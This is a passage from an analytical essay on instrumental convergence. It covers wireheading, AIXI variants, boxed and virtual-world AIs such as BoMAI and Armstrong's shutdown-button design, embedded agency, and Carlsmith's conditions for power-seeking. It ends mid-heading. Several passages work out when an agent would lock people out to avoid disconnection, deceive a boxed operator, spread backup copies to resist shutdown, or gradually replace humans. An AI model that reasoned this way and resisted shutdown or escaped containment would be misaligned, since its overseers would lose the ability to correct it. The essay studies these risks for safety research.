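A commenter in an online discussion of wireheading gave a simpler example. A chess program watches the board through a camera and has a button that replaces the camera image with a picture of a winning position. If its goal is for the image to show a win, it should press the button.

Now suppose the program keeps an internal record of where the pieces really are, and updates it to follow the real board as closely as it can. It has the rules of chess, a rough model of how its opponent plays, and a model of how the camera image depends on both the board and the button. Its goal is for the record to show a win. Pressing the button doesn't help, because the program correctly predicts that this would change the image but not the pieces.

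Suppose the program has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it can see the board, and 5 per cent if it has to guess its opponent's moves. Pressing the button raises its chance of success from 60 per cent to 100 if its goal is about the image, but lowers it to 5 per cent if its goal is about the board. An agent with a goal about the world therefore has a reason to keep its senses accurate, because it needs them to choose its moves. Both versions of the program have the same camera, so having senses does not determine whether an agent will deceive itself.

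### Could a Cartesian want paperclips?

Adele_L asked Bensinger why a Cartesian agent could not have a goal of this kind, arguing that an agent that updated a model of the world from its input could try to make as many paperclips as possible according to that model. Bensinger agreed that someone could build such an agent, and pointed to a design by the LessWrong user Alex Mennen, *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*.

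Mennen's change to the formula is small. AIXI adds up rewards, which are part of its input, so two programs that produce the same input always get the same score. Mennen moves the score inside the sum over programs and replaces the rewards with a utility function u:

Σ(q) u(q, a₁…aₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

For a paperclip maximiser, u would run the program q with those actions and count the paperclips in the world that q describes, including any in rooms that no camera shows. If the agent stuck a photograph of a full warehouse in front of its camera, u would give it no credit, because the photograph creates no paperclips in any sensible q. An earlier proposal let the utility depend on the whole history of actions and observations. The designer could then penalise actions that looked like tampering, but as Mennen points out, the agent would exploit any flaw in the list of penalised actions.

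Bensinger was not sure that this would work, because "Cartesians are weird". Such an agent might tamper with its camera because it believed that this changed reality. Some programs describe a world in which paperclips actually appear whenever the camera image changes. These programs fit the agent's input as well as the sensible ones do, and they get less weight only because they are longer. A program 20 bits longer than the sensible one has about a millionth of its weight, but if it predicts a trillion paperclips, it still adds about a million to the average. Mennen assumes that utility has an upper limit, since otherwise the sum might not converge. Depending on where it is set, a limit also reduces the influence of bizarre predictions, but a plain count of paperclips has no limit.

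An agent with an endless future can also put off acting forever. In Mennen's example, the agent can output 1 at any step n and receive a utility of 1 − 1/n, but it receives 0 if it never does. Waiting one more step is always slightly better, so an agent that always takes the best-looking action waits forever and gets nothing. Nesov's worry about machines that keep building bigger computers and never make a paperclip has the same form. Mennen proves that the problem disappears if the utilities of histories get closer and closer the longer the histories agree. Otherwise, the agent can settle for a policy within some tiny amount of the best possible score.

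Mennen's design also needs a function u that can recognise a paperclip in any program, whether the program describes the world as atoms, as vibrating strings or as something nobody has thought of. Hibbard proposed model-based utility functions, which score the agent's own model of the world. According to Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, this avoids wireheading if the agent knows something about its environment beforehand, has a utility function instead of a reward signal, and has that function refer to its internal model. They compare this to the way most people avoid addictive drugs because they can predict, using their models of the world, that addiction would change their motives in ways they would now regret.

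The method works only as well as the model. Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves while trying to dry their hair. An agent with a goal about the world depends on its senses to correct mistakes like this, but it has no reason to want favourable readings for their own sake.

### Is an agent that values only its inputs harmless?

It would be reassuring if every machine that worked from a reward signal ended up with a delusion box, because such a machine would have no use for steel, land or factories beyond what the box required. It might stop working and stay at maximum reward.

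This is plausible only if nothing can interrupt it. Suppose an agent has taken control of its reward and expects 1 unit a day for the next 10,000 days, but there is a probability p that somebody will soon disconnect it for good. It could prevent this by spending 100 days, without reward, on locking everyone out of the building. It would then get 9,900 units for certain, compared with an average of 10,000(1 − p) if it did nothing. It therefore acts whenever p is above 1 per cent, and p would probably be much higher, because people would have good reason to disconnect a machine that had stopped doing its job.

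The agent's reward reaches a maximum, but its security can always improve slightly. A small penalty for each extra precaution, such as an interruption to the reward, would eventually make it stop adding them, just as a small penalty would stop an agent from recounting a million paperclips. If machines can do the work while its reward continues, it loses nothing by having them add more walls, guards and spare power stations, and it gains from any reduction in risk. Its planning horizon also matters, because an agent that cared only about the next 50 days would never give up 100 days of reward to lock anyone out.

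Researchers have reached similar conclusions about agents that depend on people for their rewards. Muehlhauser and Hibbard describe Daniel Dewey's result that such an agent will try to replace those people with a mechanism that rewards it more reliably. Hutter asks whether the AIXI robot would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* assumes that AIXI would eventually hijack its reward, and describes an agent, BoMAI, designed to lack such ambitions in the long run.

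Unlike a paperclip maximiser, an agent like this seeks resources only for protection, so it might leave distant stars alone. It would still be about as dangerous to people near its reward channel. AIXI would also defend some parts of itself more readily than others. If someone is about to cut the cable that carries its reward, AIXI can predict a run of zeros in its future input and will try to stop them. If someone is about to melt its processor, AIXI will try to stop them only if it has learned from experience that damage to that object is followed by low reward.

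## An AI whose goal lies in a virtual world

AIXI has reason to interfere with our world because its reward comes from there. We could instead give an AI a goal in a world that exists only inside a computer, such as making as many paperclips as possible in a simulated factory. Like the Game of Life computer, the AI could have a complete and accurate model of its world, but the model would contain none of our steel, land or people. Stuart Armstrong, who collected the arguments about orthogonality in 2012, later proposed building useful AIs this way. Critics have looked for reasons such an AI might still want things in our world.

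### A model that can be exactly true

Armstrong first observes that most safety plans rely on simplified models of physical things. A sealed box still leaks heat and radio waves, and our physics may itself be wrong. But a virtual machine, which is a computer imitated by a program, follows whatever rules the programmer wrote, so a description of those rules can be exactly true. The description fails only if the physical computer runs the program incorrectly.

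Armstrong's AI runs inside a virtual machine and has a complete model of it, including itself. It considers two hypotheses. Under H₁ the model is entirely correct, and under H₂ random bits in the virtual world sometimes flip. Since nothing inside the machine can flip a bit against the rules, evidence for H₂ is evidence of interference from outside, perhaps from a faulty chip or an engineer. The AI can notice the interference without having any idea what is outside.

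The AI also has a button that stops the whole virtual world, including itself. In effect, it tries to maximise

rᵀ × [(1 − p)u + 2p],

where u is its score in the virtual world, between 0 and 1, p is the probability it gives to H₂, T is the step at which it presses the button, and r is slightly less than 1. While p is small, the AI does best by working on u. When p is large, most of the value comes from the 2, which shrinks with every step of delay, so the AI presses the button.

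Suppose a job takes 100 steps and scores 1 when finished. With r = 0.99, the AI gives up at once if p is above about 22 per cent. With r = 0.999, it carries on until p is above 83 per cent, so a patient AI tolerates a lot of suspected interference. Armstrong expected trade-offs like this. A follow-up, *AIs in virtual worlds discounted mixed utility reward*, works out when a suitable reward exists. With a discount rate of 0.99, for example, one can design an AI that keeps working at 1 per cent suspicion and shuts down at 51 per cent.

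Armstrong had first hoped for an AI that knew about our world but ignored it. It would assume that it was "machine A" and look for the best action that machine A could compute. Armstrong gave this up because the assumption fails if anyone modifies the machine. That one assumption about the AI's own hardware would bring back self-preservation, by giving the AI a reason to stop people from modifying it.

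People would use such an AI by copying its solutions. It could search a library of molecules for ones that bind to a particular protein in the model, and chemists could test the best thousand. The people who copy its designs are then its actuators, although it doesn't know it has any. Armstrong describes an AI told to cure flu in a detailed simulation. It designs a virus that makes people almost immune but kills them a few years later. If we released the virus, it would kill us too, even though the AI's plan concerned only the simulation.

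### Spectators of a toy world

A related proposal, from an online discussion of AI safety, starts from two descriptions of an AI that acts on a toy world. We can describe it as a physical program that tries to put a physical computer into a certain state, in which case hacking other computers might help. Or we can describe it as an abstract computation whose goal concerns another abstract computation. Nothing in our world could change the result of an abstract computation, just as nothing we do to a calculator changes the fact that 17 × 23 is 391, so the people running the program can only observe the result.

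The spectators could give the toy world physics close to ours and build whatever the AI designs there. If a design failed in our world, they would look for the difference in physics, correct it and try again. The proposer saw a serious danger in designs that contain agents. An agent that works out which world it is in might behave well in the toy world, then manipulate people and hack computers once somebody built it in ours. The Game of Life program had good reason to build a device that looks and reacts, so an AI might well produce such a design without any hostile intent. The proposer suggested allowing only agents that care about the toy world and build only agents like themselves, but a critic pointed out that nobody knows how to ensure this.

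### Would real computers help with a virtual goal?

One critic asked why the AI wouldn't want more computing power. It could use the extra power to think better without altering the toy world.

Whether a faster physical computer would help the AI depends on where it does its thinking. If it thinks inside the virtual machine, doubling the physical computer's speed doubles the speed of both its thoughts and the virtual factory, so it does no more thinking per virtual hour. It would benefit from *virtual* computers, and would have the usual reasons to seize them. Instrumental convergence still applies, but within the virtual world, which is one reason Armstrong advises against putting human-like minds there.

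An AI is more worrying if its thinking happens outside the toy world, as a chess program's happens outside the board. If it models itself as a program on a physical machine, real hardware is useful to it. The proposer replied that we should think of the AI as a mathematical object with its own idealised hardware. Manipulating the spectators might get more power for the physical copy, but the mathematical AI's world contains no spectators, so it would discard the plan as a waste of effort. An accurate simulation of it would do the same. This is a good answer for the mathematical AI, but engineers would still need a way to make a real machine reason as if the mathematical description of it were complete.

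Another objection is that an AI could skip the virtual factory and write virtual paperclips straight into physical memory. If each takes 1,000 bytes, a one-terabyte drive holds a billion of them. A commenter who was planning an AI of this kind worried that it would convert the universe into a computer to store more.

Whether it would do so depends on what it is maximising. If the goal is the number of virtual paperclips in memory, every memory chip on Earth is useful, and so is the material for making more. If the goal is the largest number that the virtual world's rules can produce from its starting state, paperclips written in from outside don't count, because they don't follow from the rules. The commenter wanted an AI of the second kind, which would treat an opening into our world as an error to work around, because using it would be cheating. The commenter later decided that the AI could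 reason about a virtual world without running in one.

The AI might also learn that we exist and reinterpret its goal. A capable AI would probably look for simpler models of its world and test them, and one of these might describe the toy world as a program on a computer in a larger world. That description is true of the simulation, though not of the mathematical toy world, so if the AI tests it by trying to exploit a leak, the test may succeed. A critic who made this argument thought a toy world would be safe only if it were simpler to describe alone than together with our world. When someone suggested fixing the AI's concepts in advance, the critic replied that searching through hypotheses makes an AI capable.

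An AI with the larger model would then have to decide whether steel paperclips count. They would not if its builders had defined paperclips by the virtual world's rules, but they might if it had learned the goal from examples.

### Rewards that stop when the door opens

In *Simpler, cruder, virtual world AIs*, Armstrong drops the virtual world. People physically confine the AI until a time T, reward it only for what happens before T, and then switch it off. Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter worked out a similar idea mathematically in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is a variant of AIXI.

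BoMAI's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has a fixed number of steps, and BoMAI maximises only its total reward for the current episode. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the reward for every remaining step is 0.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and at step 40 BoMAI sees a sure way to talk the operator into helping it take over the world. The operator would have to leave the room to help, and BoMAI would then lose up to 60 units of reward. The takeover would succeed too late to add anything to the episode's total, so BoMAI would keep working instead.

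Both the sealed room and the short horizon are necessary. A very capable agent with an internet connection could do a lot of damage in an hour, and an agent that cared about next year's reward would have a reason to get out of the room.

Power inside the room is still useful to BoMAI. In the discussion of Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai imagined an operator who describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI does better by saying no, because a worried operator would leave. Dai also thought BoMAI might earn high rewards by converting the operator to a persuasive and harmful world view, which could then spread. Cohen replied that nothing in BoMAI's goal selects for effects outside the room, so a catastrophic effect there would be a surprising accident. That makes a catastrophe less likely, but an unfamiliar mind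 may well have surprising effects on the people who talk to it.

### What the proof assumes

Outside power must be useless to BoMAI, and because BoMAI has to learn how its world works, its learned model must also show that such power is useless. The evidence might not rule out a model in which it is useful. One model could predict the reward that the operator gives, while another predicts the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both fit everything BoMAI has seen. Under the second model, BoMAI could expect more reward from tricking the operator into starting something outside that later changes the stored number. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, concede that the rewards are only set in silicon, "a famously mutable substrate".

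Their remedy is a penalty on working memory. Each candidate model is a program that can use unlimited memory between episodes but only a fixed number of cells, ℓ, during one. The program's initial weight includes a factor of β to the power ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 1/10, a program that needs six extra cells starts with a millionth of the weight. A model in which tampering raises reward has to compute what the operator will do outside before it can output the episode's rewards, so it has to fit part of the outside world into this small memory. A model of the room alone can compute outside events after the episode, when its memory is unlimited. At the start of each episode, BoMAI plans with the most probable model.

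The proof needs three assumptions:

- The true environment is among the models BoMAI considers. This requires such an enormous collection of models that nobody could run BoMAI in practice.
- Every sufficiently accurate model in which outside events could affect the current episode's reward needs more working memory than the true model.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.

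Under these assumptions, a severe enough penalty makes it as close to certain as desired that, from some episode onwards, BoMAI will always plan with a model in which outside power is useless.

The assumption about memory is the doubtful one. As preliminary evidence for it, Cohen and colleagues took ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard and looked up the narrowest neural network that had scored above the median on each. The networks were mostly wider for larger environments, from 20 units or fewer for the two smallest to 400 and 1,600 for two walking tasks. But both walking tasks have a state of 24 numbers, so something other than size, such as difficulty, must explain the fourfold difference in width. The assumption is also about a room compared with the same room plus the world around it, and none of the ten tasks involves that comparison.

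An earlier version penalised slow models. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a model could avoid the penalty for an unimaginably long time by storing precomputed answers for the early episodes. Cohen accepted this and later penalised memory instead.

The word "asymptotically" in the title also marks a serious limitation, because the theorem doesn't specify when the safe period begins. One commenter argued that an agent could satisfy such a guarantee by trial and error, since each failed attempt at tampering would count against the model that recommended it. One attempt might be enough to cause a disaster. Cohen wanted a proof that didn't rely on such attempts, and suspects that BoMAI would be unambitious from the start, because it should learn that opening the door ends its reward long before it knows enough about the outside to make elaborate plans. A human mentor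 also chooses BoMAI's actions whenever it explores, because an agent exploring on its own might try killing everyone just to check whether this earned a high reward.

### Not knowing and not caring

BoMAI has an input channel, and *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* notes that a sufficiently advanced version would infer that the outside world exists. BoMAI is supposed to be safe because it has no use for that world. Armstrong's AI could have thousands of virtual cameras and still know nothing about us, whereas the Game of Life computer was blind but well informed about the world its goal concerned. An AI can therefore be blind without being ignorant of our world, and vice versa.

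Ignorance of the physical world is also no guarantee that an AI won't exploit it. In a case mentioned in the discussion of toy worlds, an evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. The algorithm had no model of the room, but its designs were tested there, so those that exploited the room did well. In a simulation without those computers, the receiver would have been useless.

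If an AI's goal is about our world, its ignorance of that world protects us only until it learns the truth. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses a plan to train an AI in a series of ever larger simulations, so that it is never sure it has reached the real world and behaves well in case its makers are watching. The page notes that today's AIs can already tell in many circumstances when someone is testing them. An AI that saw through this plan would still have its original goal and would now know where to pursue it. In Armstrong's design, the same discovery would give the AI a reason to press the button.

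An AI might even know a lot about our world and have no goals for it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a system that can forecast the effects of its own forecasts, but whose training never rewards it for causing them. It could predict that announcing a bank's collapse would cause a run on the bank, with no reason to want one. People would still act on the announcement, so the design also needs limits on which forecasts are released.

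## An agent that is part of the world it plans for

AIXI's formula treats the agent's computer as outside the world, and Armstrong's designs are meant to keep our world out of the AI's plans. A machine that made steel paperclips could not be separated from the world in either way. It would run on chips that wear out, share a power grid with other users and take up land that it might prefer to use for factories. Some people argue that this would make it treat us gently, or that it would fight for its survival only if we tried to confine it. Both arguments depend on how being part of the world affects an agent's planning.

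### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only on the screen and affects only through the controller. His mind is big enough to hold every game he might be playing. Emmy is playing real life, which contains her. She has no fixed boundary that all signals cross. She is smaller than the world she has to understand, she can study and change herself, and she is made of the same sort of stuff as everything around her.

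These difficulties overlap. A large enough world might contain a second robot with Emmy's program and memories. Like the twin in the prisoner's dilemma, it would make the same decisions as her, so it is unclear whether she controls one robot or two, and which parts of the world count as her.

The paperclip argument says that an agent compares the results of its possible actions and takes the action with the best result. Alexei can do this by imagining what each button would do. Emmy's choice is part of the world she is reasoning about, and if she knows herself well enough, she can predict it. She then has to work out what would follow from actions she knows she won't take.

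Demski and Garrabrant show how badly this can go. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it wants money. It looks for a proof that $5 is the better choice, and if it finds none it takes the $10. Consider this statement:

If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0.

If the agent proved this statement, it would take the $5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because logicians count "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that a statement is true if provable can also prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

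A little uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. An agent that almost always takes the left path might reason that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that going right would therefore be a disaster.

The Game of Life program avoids the trap when it only has to reach a target. If it proves that returning 17 fills the board, it returns 17 and the board fills. The problem arises when an agent has to compare the action it will take with those it won't. Demski and Garrabrant argue that nobody can yet say in general what it means for an embedded agent to choose the best action, while the paperclip argument takes that meaning for granted. They don't predict that intelligent machines will leave $10 notes on the table, since people manage to pick them up.

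### Why its model stays incomplete

A computer that recorded every bit of its own memory would have no memory left for anything else. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this limit. They model the agent as a small machine inside a world like the Game of Life, where every cell follows the same local rule. The size of the machine's internal state limits which patterns of behaviour it can produce, so there are always some it cannot. Adding memory raises the limit but never removes it, because the world is always larger than the machine.

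They also ask when such an agent should go on learning. Their measure, "interactivity", is

K(future) − K(future | past),

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, without and then with its past behaviour to work from. The measure is high when the behaviour is complicated but the agent's past makes it predictable. An agent that tries to maximise a practical version of it does worse if it ever stops learning. In their experiment the agent observed nothing except its own actions, and some neural networks still managed to keep finding new things to learn. This result depends on the goal, however. A paperclip maker in a quiet factory might learn all it needed and stop.

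Another obstacle arises because the model is part of the world it describes, and more memory would not remove it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of an unfinished road. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong, so no map can be accurate, however much the mapmaker knows. A paperclip maximiser could meet the same problem if its owner could read its forecasts and wanted to defeat them.

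Learning is harder too. AIXI's guarantees about good behaviour assume that the true world is one of its guesses. If the true world is too big to be one of an agent's guesses, the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever.

Such an agent could still know the laws of physics exactly. Demski and Garrabrant allow that Emmy might know the true physics and the starting conditions, yet work out their consequences only roughly. She would then be like a chess player who knows all the rules but can't predict well how the game will go.

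The factory agent that foresaw all ten days is therefore a poor guide to a real machine, which can't be sure which parts will fail or when its owner will try to switch it off. A real machine needs to guard against events it can't predict, so in this respect being part of the world strengthens the case for the usual instrumental goals.

### Successors and subordinates

An agent too small for its task has reason to grow, build a more capable successor or divide the work. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between Emmy building a successor that shares her goal and keeping that goal herself over time, since her future self is one more object in the world. She has to trust it without predicting everything it will do, much as a driver plans a route without planning every turn of the wheel.

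Dividing the work among subsystems can also go wrong. A paperclip maximiser might create a subsystem whose only goal is to increase the stock of steel. Making paperclips uses up steel, so the subsystem has a reason to stop the factory, and perhaps to give the rest of the machine misleading reports. A subsystem with conflicting goals can also arise by accident. A search through many possible programs for one that gets steel may find a program that has other aims and does well in tests because doing well keeps it running.

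An embedded agent may therefore fail to keep its goal even though it has strong reason to keep it. This would disrupt the plan to make paperclips but would not necessarily make the machine safer, because if the steel department took over, it would need much the same mines.

### A world that computes its agent

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) tried to describe such an agent with an equation. They had already studied agents whose code the environment could change, as in their work on the delusion box. This paper extends that work in two stages.

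They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment, while a separate machine of unlimited power still does its computation. At each step the agent proposes a new version of itself, and the environment determines what it becomes. The agent no longer needs an input channel, because the environment can write anything directly into its memory. A camera image and brain damage are then both changes that the environment makes to the agent.

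Next they remove the separate machine, so that the environment does the agent's thinking too. The value of a history is now

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

Here πₜ is the agent's whole state at step t, including its code and memory. The world's laws, ρ, give the probability of each next state. The utility function u scores the history so far, and γₜ is the weight given to that step. The formula contains no actions and no maximum. AIXI's formula assumes that the best action is still chosen after its computer has melted, but in this one the melted computer's behaviour follows from ρ.

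The only choice comes at the start, when someone picks the best initial program π₁ of at most a given length. Orseau and Ring say that the programmers make the genuine choice, and that they too are part of the world.

Orseau and Ring's example is a pattern in the Game of Life with a "heart", a group of cells that has to keep its shape. The score is 1 for every step that the heart survives, and stray gliders can destroy it, so the best starting pattern may have to detect gliders and dodge them. But Orseau and Ring note that the score could instead count live cells anywhere on the board. The best pattern would then not need to survive, and would resemble cousin_it's machine, which turned itself into blocks. The pattern also doesn't have to contain any record of the score it is maximising, so a machine like that could fill the board without having a goal record to protect or tamper with.

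The equation defines the best agent but gives little insight into how that agent would think. Demski and Garrabrant object that it relies on a superintelligent designer who looks at the world from outside, which an embedded agent can't do. Wyeth and Hutter think the model captures all the problems of embeddedness but assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

They prefer a version of AIXI that uses a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. When any definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. It lets an agent reason about a world that contains other agents as powerful as itself. The agent still needs unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would regard an upgrade.

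### What the agent needs

Together, the cases so far suggest that an embedded agent needs five things for the whole paperclip argument to apply to it. Nobody has proved that the list is complete.

| What the agent needs | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| A goal about our world | It wants our resources only to protect something else, such as a reward signal, or not at all. |
| A world model that includes itself | Self-preservation, keeping its goal and improving its thinking, unless experience teaches it to protect its hardware. |
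| Recognition that its later actions matter | Self-preservation, keeping its goal, and gathering anything it would use only in later decisions. |
| Adequate actuators | It has the same reasons for all five instrumental goals, but lacks the means. |
| A way to correct errors | Long projects of every kind, including staying in working order and passing on its goal intact. |

An agent can have a model of itself without recognising that its later actions matter. On day 5, the factory agent gave up 300 clips to prevent the switch-off because it expected to make 1,700 afterwards. Another agent might know exactly which computer it runs on but leave its own future work out of the calculation. It would compare making 300 clips with making none, carry on producing and let the owner switch it off. Such an agent has no reason to protect itself, but it could still be dangerous if one action was enough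 to cause harm. The Game of Life program, for example, didn't have to consider later decisions, because its single output set off everything else.

Some error correction happens entirely inside the machine and needs no senses. Suppose an agent stores its goal on a disk that has a 1 per cent chance of corruption each year. If it keeps three copies and at the end of each year restores any copy that differs from the other two, it loses the goal only if at least two copies fail in the same year, which has a chance of about 1 in 3,400. But the agent can't learn this way that a mine has collapsed. To handle a collapse, it needs an input channel, a plan that works whether or not the mine has collapsed, or a device at the mine that can sense and react.

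Arms and legs are not on the list, because whether an agent needs them depends on its plan.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reached a similar position from another direction. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the kind of AI that might try to take power from people. It has three properties:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as research, engineering, hacking or persuasion.
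- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans towards objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models are good enough to show what it would gain from having power over people and its surroundings.

These conditions do not require a body. Carlsmith explicitly does not assume that the system has any particular opportunities to act, and says that a system that can only answer questions could be an agent. The system also does not have to learn while it runs or be able to modify itself. Self-driving cars have cameras and wheels, and some of them seemed to Carlsmith to plan, but not to have strategic awareness, because their models covered little beyond the road. By this test, a self-driving car can be further from the dangerous kind of AI than a program that only prints text.

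Agentic planning covers the goal and part of the world model on the longer list, and strategic awareness covers much of the rest of the model. Only advanced capability implies actuators and error correction, since a system that can out-hack or out-persuade any human must have some way to affect computers or people. The argument also assumes some input, though a text prompt is enough, because Carlsmith defines misbehaviour by how a system responds to the inputs it receives.

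One response to Carlsmith is that the AI itself need not plan or have strategic awareness, because people could supply both. The requirements would then be split between a machine and its users, as when chemists make what a simulation has designed.

Carlsmith returned to the subject in February 2025, in a series of essays on the alignment problem, and thought that some of the earlier work had left instrumental convergence too vague. The new account adds that the agent must stick to its plans and care about a long enough stretch of the future. It must also do better, by its own standards, by going rogue than by taking the best alternative. In symbols, it goes rogue if

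pS + (1 − p)F > N,

where p is its chance of success, S and F are how it values success and failure, and N is how it values the best option that doesn't involve seizing power. S also reflects anything it dislikes doing on the way.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to make a million clips if it obeys, a billion if it takes over and none if it tries to take over and fails. It should try whenever its chance of success is above 0.1 per cent. An AI that also cared about honesty might put a much lower value on a takeover achieved by lying. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that an agent may not pursue survival if its other goals outweigh it.

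### Would a fragile machine be gentle?

Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, argues that an embedded agent would have a reason to look after people even if its goal gave them no weight. Neyer is responding to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, in which an agent without regard for people takes the resources they live on. Neyer objects that the model's agent knows everything, is separate from its resources and never has to repair them. Any one of these simplifications might be harmless, but Neyer thinks that together they hide the agent's main danger, that it might destroy itself by mistake.

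A real AI depends on processors, cooling pumps and cables, which all eventually break. Replacing them takes a world economy that the AI only partly understands. If it used up a resource that one of its own suppliers depended on, it could die. It is therefore safe for the AI to overestimate how much of the world it depends on, and so to support the people in it. Growth makes the problem worse, since a bigger machine has more parts to keep track of. Making copies of itself might not help, because two copies in different data centres could each conclude that the other was damaged.

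Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who replied to the post, expected that a highly capable AI could solve most of these problems. Ngo also thought an AI would trust its own copies far more than it trusted the rest of the world. Donald Hobson, another commenter, saw a contradiction in Neyer's picture of an AI that relies on people with quite different goals but fears an exact copy of itself. Three copies could settle a dispute by majority vote.

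*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives some support to Ngo and Hobson. Its agents predict their own actions as well as everyone else's, and treat their own decisions as evidence about what similar agents will decide. If the true universe is among the possibilities they consider, their predictions become accurate in the long run. They also start with a bias towards universes that contain agents like themselves, because a description that uses one program twice is shorter than a description of two different programs.

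Suppose two such agents can each respect the other's data centre or raid it. Each gets 3 if both show respect and 1 if both raid, while a lone raider gets 5 and its victim gets nothing. If an agent thinks the other will make the same choice as itself with probability s, it expects 3s from respect and 5 − 4s from raiding. Respect is better when s is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. This calculation assumes that each agent wants its own reward. Undamaged copies of a paperclip maximiser would have even less reason to fight, because they would be counting the same paperclips. People are much less like the AI than its copies are, so this reasoning protects them less.

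Ngo's most effective reply is that an AI's dependence on people is a good reason not to kill them suddenly, but not a reason to avoid gradually replacing them with machines. Suppose that with people maintaining it, an AI makes 100 million clips a year and has a 2 per cent chance of breaking down for good each year. On average it would last 50 years and make 5 billion clips. With robots instead of people, and the whole planet to use, it would make a billion a year. If the robots gave it a 50 per cent chance of breaking down each year, it would last two years on average and make only 2 billion, so it should keep the people. Once the robots had brought the risk below 20 per cent, it would make more clips without the people. It would also have a reason to improve the robots from the beginning.

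Neyer agreed that the discussion should move to how such a replacement would happen, but doubted that it would take little effort or few resources. People repair themselves, run on about 90 watts and consist of common materials. Neyer had worked on data centres at Google and knew how hard it was to get a robot to plug an optical cable back in reliably. Hobson answered that robots ten times slower than people could still be good enough, since even a million years is a short delay for an agent with plans for the galaxy. The difficulty with cables is also weak evidence about the robots a superintelligence could build, because it concerned the robots of the time.

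Even while an AI depends on people, it won't necessarily treat them kindly. Ngo pointed out that rulers who needed cheap labour have often enslaved people. Neyer agreed that this was a danger, but thought it would require a single world government, because otherwise free countries would attack the AI's hardware elsewhere.

Neyer is right that an agent that can't foresee everything should be slow to destroy what it can't replace. Killing everyone is irreversible, but an agent that waits can usually change course later. This gives people some protection for as long as the AI needs them, and a reason to notice when it is about to stop needing them. Neyer's suggested warning sign is a sealed data centre that repairs itself and needs only discarded electronics from outside.

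### Does confinement create a reason to survive?

An argument from an online discussion of containment starts with an AI that has copied itself onto many computers. Switching one off hardly matters to it, just as losing a few cells hardly matters to us. As people switch off more of them, the AI is confined to fewer places and each further loss matters more to it. On this view, scarcity leads to self-preservation, so confining an AI creates the motive we were afraid of. The argument's conclusion is that we should either control an AI completely or leave it enough freedom that it doesn't feel threatened.

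The part about single computers is correct. Suppose each computer has a 10 per cent chance of being switched off, independently of the others, and the AI expects to make a billion clips if at least one survives. With only one computer, it should give up as many as 100 million clips to make that computer safe. With six, the chance of losing them all is one in a million, so making one of them safe is worth only 1,000 clips. The theorem about power supports the same conclusion, since losing one computer out of six removes very few of the AI's options.

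But spare computers are a form of self-preservation, and an AI that has them has little reason to worry about losing one because it has already spread. Moving from one computer to two cuts the chance of losing everything from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, which is worth 90 million clips. An AI on one machine would therefore have a strong reason to spread before anyone tried to confine it, and Carlsmith lists making unauthorised backup copies among the ways an AI might seek power.

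The calculation also assumes that the shutdowns are independent. If the people who switch off the first computer plan to switch off the rest, six computers may be little safer than one, and the AI has reason to resist at once. Losing computing power with each machine would give it another reason to resist, because a maximiser can always use more.

Confinement also doesn't give an AI a reason to survive if its goal doesn't. BoMAI works in a sealed room, but its goal doesn't depend on anything that happens after its current episode ends. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes the resistance to shutdown that researchers have seen in AI agents to their goals, tools and awareness of their situation rather than to a survival instinct. Confinement takes away tools. It can make the last computer an AI has more valuable to the AI while leaving the AI less able to defend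 it.

An AI left free would stay calm only because switching off one of its computers would no longer stop it. The argument is more reasonable about the danger of half-finished containment. An AI is most likely to fight when it can see that people are trying to contain it and it still has some means of stopping them, so it is safer to confine it before it has spread than to track down its copies afterwards.

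## The argument that an AI needs a body before it is worth fearing

The paperclip argument does not require an embedded agent to have arms, legs or conscious experience. Some writers disagree because they think goals, understanding or intelligence can exist only in something that interacts with the world through a body, or only in something that has to keep that body alive. If they are right, a program trained on text could never become a paperclip maximiser, however large it grew.

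### Rao's argument

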